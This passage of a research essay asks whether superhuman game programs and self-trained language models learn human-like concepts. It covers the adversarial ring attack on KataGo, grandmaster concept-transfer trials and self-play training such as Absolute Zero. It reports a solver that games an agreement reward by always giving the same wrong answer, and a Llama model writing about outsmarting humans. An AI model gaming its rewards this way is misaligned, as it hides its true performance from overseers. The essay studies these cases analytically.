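The probes may have been weak. McGrath and colleagues trained each of their probes for yes-or-no concepts on at least 50,000 positions, whereas Lomasov and colleagues drew their standard examples from a collection of only 1,500. Their most flexible probe received the activations for the entire position, about 81,000 numbers, and did worst. It identified control of the centre with 57% accuracy, while a simpler probe reached 77%. Additional activations can't remove information, so the flexible probe probably had too few examples to learn from. But the same simple probe,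 trained on the same examples, also did worse in later layers, so something must change within the network. The experiment shows that the concepts become harder to read in later layers, but not that foreign concepts replace them.

The team's second test used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from such games, and probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on them. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns without understanding the ideas. They give the drop as 10–20%, but their listed results show falls of 1 to 12 percentage points. For control of the centre, the simple probe went from 77% to 73%. Part of this modest loss could come from differences in how the two sets of experts chose their examples.

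Networks do not always become harder to interpret as they get stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) describes a chess transformer that represents each square of the board separately, which lets researchers trace its activity back to particular squares. The design added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and made the network easier to interpret.

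### Whether capable learners converge on the same concepts

Under two hypotheses, findings like those from AlphaZero should be common. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas capture nearly everything about its molecules that matters at a distance. If the hypothesis is right, any learner that needs to predict such a system efficiently would arrive at similar concepts, whether or not people had taught it.

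In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared model of reality, a claim they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represented as most similar, did the same for the captions in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. In 2025, Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence from text alone. They learned to translate one model's numerical representations of texts into another's without any matching examples, which would hardly work if the two were organised in unrelated ways.

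Language models might resemble each other simply because they have read much of the same human writing. AlphaZero is a better test of convergence in this respect, because it was given the rules of chess but no human knowledge of how to play. The results support the idea that it converged with people on basic concepts such as material and king safety. The probes used to study it were imperfect and looked only for known concepts, so they provide little evidence about whether the rest of its knowledge is equally familiar.

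Brian Cheung, one of the researchers behind the Platonic hypothesis, has since argued in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026) that convergence with people should not be the goal. He is addressing researchers who measure progress by how closely a network's activity matches a brain's. He accepts resemblance as a useful sign of competence up to human level, but he thinks that beyond that level, forcing a system to process information as people do would limit it to what people can do. He would judge a system by whether it achieves the goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries, and keep brain-like models for studying the brain.

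Cheung's main example is AlphaGo's Move 37, but it doesn't quite fit his claim. The move was unlike what people would play, but that isn't evidence that AlphaGo's internal features were unlike people's. AlphaGo's network had learned from human games, and its search found the move. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess, and many human concepts can still be read from its network. Even greater ability might still require unfamiliar concepts, which is Cheung's more cautious point.

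Go programs illustrate a weakness in his proposal to judge systems by results. Judged that way, they appeared to have mastered the game.

### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned from self-play by a method close to AlphaZero's, with a few additions, such as an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned only from its own moves, so training rewarded it for finding KataGo's mistakes rather than for imitating good play.

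The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This trick has little to do with concepts. Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass in such situations, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary found a real weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring in time, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

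Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment. The adversary's last two win rates are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more, but even at the lower end it wins more than half its games.

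Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but people who learn the weakness it found can exploit it themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same method against several leading programs.

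KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained the likely cause in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). A group survives if it has two eyes. As a rule of thumb, players consider an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, where two eyes that look false may keep the whole group alive. Such loops are rare in self-play, and KataGo's network apparently evaluates them using patterns that fit ordinary groups.

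The network does respond to whether a ring is closed. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, which either closes the ring or leaves it open. KataGo's activity was similar in both up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few places in layer 26. A probe might well be able to read from that layer whether the ring is closed, even though the network still evaluates the position incorrectly.

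### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 simulations per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move, still using rings.

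Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had been trained further, and added two of their own. First, they trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds, each against the other's latest version. Second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

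| Defence | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Won by the new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of convolution | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on, but not against a newly trained one. The new attacks differed in the size of the ring, the stones inside it or how crowded the board was. People found these variations no harder to handle, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The defences still made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

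The transformer's failure rules out convolution as the sole cause. Network architecture still has some effect. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and resists the original adversary better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause. A program that plays only against itself may have little reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

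They also found a mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones, apparently because it evaluates the position as if it could then take one back. That recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. An adversary that provoked this error won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move, though more search largely prevents the error. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves illegal under this rule, so it had the relevant information but had not learned when it matters.

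According to Wu, by March 2026 KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers had added many more examples by hand. He still considers the problem unsolved in principle, since groups can compete for liberties in so many ways that some will always be missing from the examples.

### Superhuman play without an amateur's concept

In ordinary play KataGo is still stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by choosing an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper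 羊城晚报. Shin needed a head start in normal play, whereas an amateur who knew about rings could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and win.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. If having a concept means judging most examples correctly, KataGo now has this one. But a person who understands that a ring can run out of liberties like any other group can apply this to large and small rings, on empty and crowded boards. By that stricter standard, KataGo still lacks the concept, because its success depends on having practised with similar cases.

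The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo. Wu points out that looped groups confuse people too, until someone explains them. Nobody has trained an adversary on thousands of games against a person whose memory is wiped after each one, and doing so might uncover strange human errors too. But people do have an ability that KataGo lacks. They can learn the idea from an explanation and a few examples, and can change their play after one bad loss. KataGo's network stays fixed during a match, and correcting the mistake took many new training games.

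These results do not show that human games would have protected KataGo. None of the defences used human games, and large rings are unusual in human play too. A general rule about liberties helps people handle cases they have never seen. If a human prior could repair the weakness, it might have to be that rule or a better way of learning from explanations, rather than more examples of human play.

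The attacks also show that agreement between independently trained networks is weak evidence that they have found the concept a person would use, or even a correct one. Human players have used the ring attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, all developed separately from KataGo, and the vision transformer learned the same mistake from its own games. These programs converged on a way of judging groups that is wrong for rings. A probe that read from KataGo's activity whether a group was safe could miss the problem too. It would probably score very well on positions from ordinary games, because those contain hardly any cases where KataGo's judgement differs from the human concept.

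## What people have learned from superhuman players

A probe can't find a concept that people lack, so researchers have to start from the program's own choices, extract something that explains them, and see whether strong players can learn it. One team has done this with chess grandmasters. Professional Go players, who have studied with superhuman programs since about 2017, provide a larger but less controlled test.

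### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero's search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in the network's activity that could explain a whole plan, not just one position. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

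In each position, AlphaZero's search has a preferred line of play and many lines that it examined and rejected. The team compared the activations of one layer along both kinds of line, and looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the same for a rejected line. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition, so the method also needs to require a minimum difference between the two sides. Of the sets of weights that qualify, it picks the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero.

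Suppose a layer had only three activations. They are (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 1.1, 0.1) after two successive moves in the preferred line, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) in the rejected line. Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line both times, so the method would put all the weight on it. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones removes candidates that fit a single pair by chance.

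Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first tried the method on themes that chess players had already labelled. In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they report that pushing the network's activity towards the direction for a theme made it solve more puzzles on that theme, which means the direction affects its choice of move.

### Filtering the candidates

Most candidates are useless because they fit only one position or restate something familiar. The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each candidate, the team collected more positions in which the same v separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student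 on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tests whether the concept is missing from human games. The team ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic activity patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild v from each set, using the same number of patterns from both. A candidate passed only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns the team used. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter, so about 17 out of an initial 1,000 would survive both.

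Passing the second filter is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. The filter compares only positions that arose in games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that opponents seldom allow.

Each surviving concept became a set of puzzles. Each puzzle is a position that fits the concept, and the solution is AlphaZero's move.

### The trial with four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any explanation or name for the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores without saying whose they are:

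| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural" and very complicated. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to attack a knight and provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better there because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and would be lost without it. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the moved pawn would also give White a target for a pawn attack. The grandmaster solved none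 of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved giving up material for more space. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could respond with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there.

### How much the trial shows

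Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes were rises. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small given their own counts. A net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The reported error would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but with the larger one the gain is less than three standard errors from zero, so the evidence is weaker.

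The trial also had no control group. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might teach a grandmaster to look for odd, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the network students. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could have raised or lowered the grandmasters' scores, and four puzzles per concept are too few to ensure that these differences cancel out. Kramnik had also already helped to study AlphaZero's games.

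It is also uncertain whether the grandmasters learned concepts in the strict sense. The researchers admit they can't say exactly what two puzzles from the same set have in common. They describe most of the ideas as familiar elements in unusual combinations, such as provoking a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice. People might already know all the elements and lack only the combination.

The first filter limits the result most because it keeps only concepts that a network can learn from a small set of examples, so the trial couldn't have revealed an unteachable one. Many of the 97.6% that failed probably represented nothing useful, so they aren't evidence of unteachable concepts either. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, and what is easy for them to learn may be hard for a person, or the reverse.

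### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They measured the quality of a move by comparing it with KataGo's choice:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

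If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made the game's sequence of moves differ from every earlier recorded game. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

Quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The team's statistical model, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game, gives these average differences in quality, in percentage points:

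| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| The move that made the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals' new moves used to be 0.61 points worse than their other moves. New moves improved the most, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. This fits the idea that players got better at choosing which new moves to try, but it doesn't show that novelty itself improved their play.

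Other changes around 2016 could in principle explain the rise, so the timing and the comparison between players matter. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found an improvement in a separate analysis of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews this work and reports that quality stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Young players gained the most. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service differs from civilian life in other ways, but this is the closest the field evidence comes to a control group.

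### Memorised moves or better judgement

Players might simply have memorised what the programs recommend. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have become new by move 21.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, which would take a player out of a memorised line.
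- Players left known sequences earlier even in games where the new move was not KataGo's choice.
- The team added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had come before 2016. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

Together these results make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show how much the players understand. Someone who has studied thousands of a program's moves may develop a feeling for the positions it rates highly, and use it well in new games, without knowing why those positions are good. That feeling would still count as a concept in the sense used here, because it guides judgement. Professionals also learn from KataGo and are scored by it, so those who adopted its mistakes, such as its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups, would score well for them. Still, learning from a much stronger player should help on the whole.

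Professional Go players train daily by reproducing moves that programs suggest, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. A February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article by Michelle Kim, which towforce (2026) quotes on a computer-chess forum, reports that even top players don't understand all of these moves. Lee Sedol compares the practice to copying from an answer key.

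### How deep and lasting the change was

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s introduced many.

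Beheim measured something different from Shin and colleagues. A player who opens traditionally and then tries a new move at move seven raises Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty but leaves the first two moves unchanged. Superhuman programs seem to have changed many details within openings that people already used. Those openings were already close to what programs trained without human games had found. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites a related result from replays of matches spanning 300 years. Players' moves agreed more and more often with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, even before the program existed, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017.

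In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, and used KataGo to estimate how strongly a change in one would affect the others. Their measure of "tension" is high when many parts of the board depend on each other. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then stayed above its old level and close to a strong program's. Better play alone doesn't explain the increase, since tension falls as amateurs improve.

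The study's title claims more than the data support. The rise began in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were too weak to teach professionals much. Online play was spreading ideas faster in the same period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the variety of openings was already shrinking before superhuman programs arrived. Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate, while programs' error rates seem to stay low. People have learned to enter more complicated positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

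### Large bets in poker

In poker, people can state exactly what they learned. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had worked out its strategy from the rules, without imitating human games. Noam Brown, who created Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Opponents with the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

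A simplified case shows why such an overbet can work. Suppose the player who bets B into a pot of P has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when the share of bluffs is

q = B / (P + 2B)

When the pot is $100, one in three $100 bets can be a bluff. For $10,000 bets, the share rises to 49.8%, or nearly one bluff for every strong hand. The larger bet therefore lets players profit from more worthless hands, if they bluff in the right proportion.

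Strong players knew they could bet this much, but associated such bets with weak players who made them for no reason. They had to learn when overbets work and how to balance them. Brown, one of the program's creators, recalls that the professionals left the match intending to use overbets more, and says the technique has become much more popular in high-stakes games. His account is not based on a count of bets, but it describes an idea that people had dismissed and could then readily learn.

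### A strategy understood but not fully adopted

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop another Diplomacy program, learned from Diplodocus, whose training kept it close to human play. Diplodocus often played Germany with fleets instead of armies at the start. This supports an attack on Scandinavia but leaves the border with France weakly defended, so it works only if France doesn't attack. Most players controlling France didn't attack because they didn't see a German fleet as a threat.

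Zijlstra can explain this plan and has adopted part of it. In the account Dharna and colleagues publish, Zijlstra describes fighting harder for areas that are easy to hold, even if that means losing home territory, and seeking an early alliance with France when playing Germany. This helped Zijlstra match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. Zijlstra suspects that playing the whole opening would improve experienced players' average results, but still won't do it because it could ruin a game that would otherwise go very well.

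This need not be a failure of understanding, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cautious opening always earns 20% of the points, while a bold one earns 50% in half of all games and nothing in the rest. The bold opening averages 25%, so a program trained to maximise its average score chooses it. A player who values a result by its square root values the cautious opening at √0.20 ≈ 0.45 and the bold one at 0.5 × √0.50 ≈ 0.35, so they choose the cautious one even if they agree with the program about every probability.

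In the preprint on the chess trial, Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, which counted as wrong. They also observed that people sometimes prefer a slightly weaker move that leaves less room for error. This can be sensible, because a person who starts a complicated plan also has to calculate the rest of it. Asking each player both "What would AlphaZero play?" and "What would you play?" would separate knowing AlphaZero's move from choosing to play it. A wrong answer to the first question suggests that the player hasn't learned the idea. If the player answers it correctly but chooses a different move, the reason is more likely to be risk, habit or limited calculation.

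### Which ideas people could learn

Most of this evidence concerns unfamiliar ideas, which are new but learnable. Overbets and Diplodocus's use of fleets are clear examples, since people can explain them and have used at least part of them. The Go data provide larger-scale but less direct evidence that people can learn such ideas. The grandmasters' results also support this, but would be weak evidence alone.

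Some of the programs' reasons also seem to be unsurveyable. A grandmaster can learn to provoke a pawn move before retreating a bishop, but has to calculate particular lines to know whether the queen sacrifice works, and has to calculate again in the next position. A person who learns the general idea still can't check it the way the program can. This may be partly why Shin Jin-seo still needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo in 2026, after professionals had studied with such programs for years.

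None of these cases shows an idea that people cannot learn, but they could hardly have shown one. Field records show only what people adopted, and the chess trial began by discarding any concept that a student network failed to learn. The remaining gap between people and programs could come from speed and accuracy, from poor teaching, or from ideas that people cannot learn. To look for such ideas, researchers would have to keep the discarded concepts that demonstrably improve AlphaZero's play, let people practise with them for months, and test whether those people predict AlphaZero's moves better than players who practised on other positions.

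## Language models trained with little or no human text

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules of a game, language models usually start from human writing. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in trillions of words of text. This produces a base model, which developers then usually train on worked solutions and ratings from people. Since 2025, several teams have tried to do without some of this human material.

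### Without human solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep a model from finding better ways to reason, which is a version of the ceiling argument. So they gave a base model problems without worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model earned a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by an automatic check, when its answer matched the known one or its program passed the tests. It earned a second reward just for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

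The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward r with the others:

score = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

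R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to teach this.

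The model had probably seen such examples anyway, because its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion words and word fragments from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They credit pretraining with supplying plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could build on.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model also followed instructions poorly. To correct these problems, the team built a second model, R1. They first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added reinforcement learning, more examples and rewards based on preferences.

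| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples only | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The middle column shows that training on a few thousand examples could not replace reinforcement learning. The final scores give little evidence that the human style did lasting harm. R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on one competition and worse on the other, but such competitions have too few problems for small differences to mean much. R1-Zero kept a small lead on the science questions, but the two models' training differed in too many ways to tell whether the examples caused it.

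To reflect a human preference, the team rewarded R1 during training for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. They tested this reward separately on a smaller model with seven billion weights, where mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Making the reasoning readable, which can help people oversee a model, therefore reduced performance only slightly in this case.

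The mixed language is weak evidence that the model was moving beyond human concepts, because someone who reads both languages could follow it. Guo and colleagues suspect that it arose because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English. Other experiments also suggest that pretraining is the cause. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, models' reasoning drifts back to the language that dominated their pretraining. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a reward for consistent language made a small multilingual model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English.

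### Without human problems

R1-Zero still needed problems and answers from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write its own problems and solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. With the input 3, its output is 7. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

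- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given a short description and some pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, write a program that also works for hidden pairs.

Python, the programming language, runs each proposed program and supplies the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward for proposing a task depends on the solver's average success rate, s:

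proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one it gets right in seven earns 0.125. A task it always or never solves earns nothing.

The team tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares them with models that started from the same base but were trained on human-written problems.

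| Base model and further training | Human problems used | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, none | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| The same, AceCoder (coding problems) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| The same, ORZ (mathematics problems) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

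Zhao and colleagues stress that their best model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size that had practised on human problems. But their model started from the coding version of Qwen, while the earlier one, ORZ, started from the general version. When both methods started from the general version, practice on human mathematics problems worked slightly better than practice on problems the model set itself. More surprisingly, practice with small programs raised mathematics scores by more than ten points, whether the model started from the coding version or the general one.

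The method depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining. The coding version of Qwen gained more than the general version, and among coding models the gains rose with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Training the model to propose better tasks mattered less. The average fell by only 1.4 points when the team trained just the solver, so the general model could already write useful problems.

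While solving a task, one of the models, a version of Meta's Llama, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several worrying passages from the same model, and conclude that such systems still need oversight. Llama had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes stories about machines outwitting people. Showing that self-play caused the passage would require comparing how often Llama writes such things before and after self-play training.

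### Whether self-set problems keep a model improving

Attempts to build on Absolute Zero have run into two problems. Training can collapse, or it can stop producing gains.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that whether self-play collapsed depended mainly on how proposed tasks were filtered. Their model predicted the outputs of Python programs and was about 14% accurate before self-play. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even when the reward compared each answer with the program's actual output. The proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

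The team also tried rewarding agreement among the solver's own answers. Without the filter, the solver exploited this reward by learning to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. With the filter, the same reward worked nearly as well as one based on the correct output. The model still plateaued, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems.

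Other researchers describe the same difficulty. Models that write their own training problems drift towards trivial or unsolvable ones, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026). The problems can also look varied but exercise the same few skills, which *R-Diverse* (2026) calls a "diversity illusion". Once a model has learned what it can from its own problems, further training mostly teaches it to copy itself, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026).

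*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that the cause is a difference between games and language. Questions in ordinary language have no automatic check like the rules of Go, so a model that proposes questions can earn its reward even if it hasn't learned what makes a question hard. Similarly, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that problems a model sets for itself work well in areas with a reliable automatic check, such as formal proofs.

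Even with a reliable check, a model may improve because it has more data rather than because it has become a better teacher. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, separated these two effects. A model with four billion weights wrote programs in Lua and tried to predict each output four times. Programs it got wrong at least once joined a growing training set, with their correct outputs. Schröder then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set and used the result to propose the next batch. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7% over three rounds, as the training set grew to 2,100 programs.

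For comparison, Schröder trained the model once on 2,100 programs that the original model had proposed, and it scored 14.6%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a better proposer, and the remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance. The method also didn't improve a larger model with 27 billion weights. Three rounds are too few to tell whether improvement would have continued, but they don't show the accelerating progress one might expect from self-play.

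### New abilities or more reliable old ones

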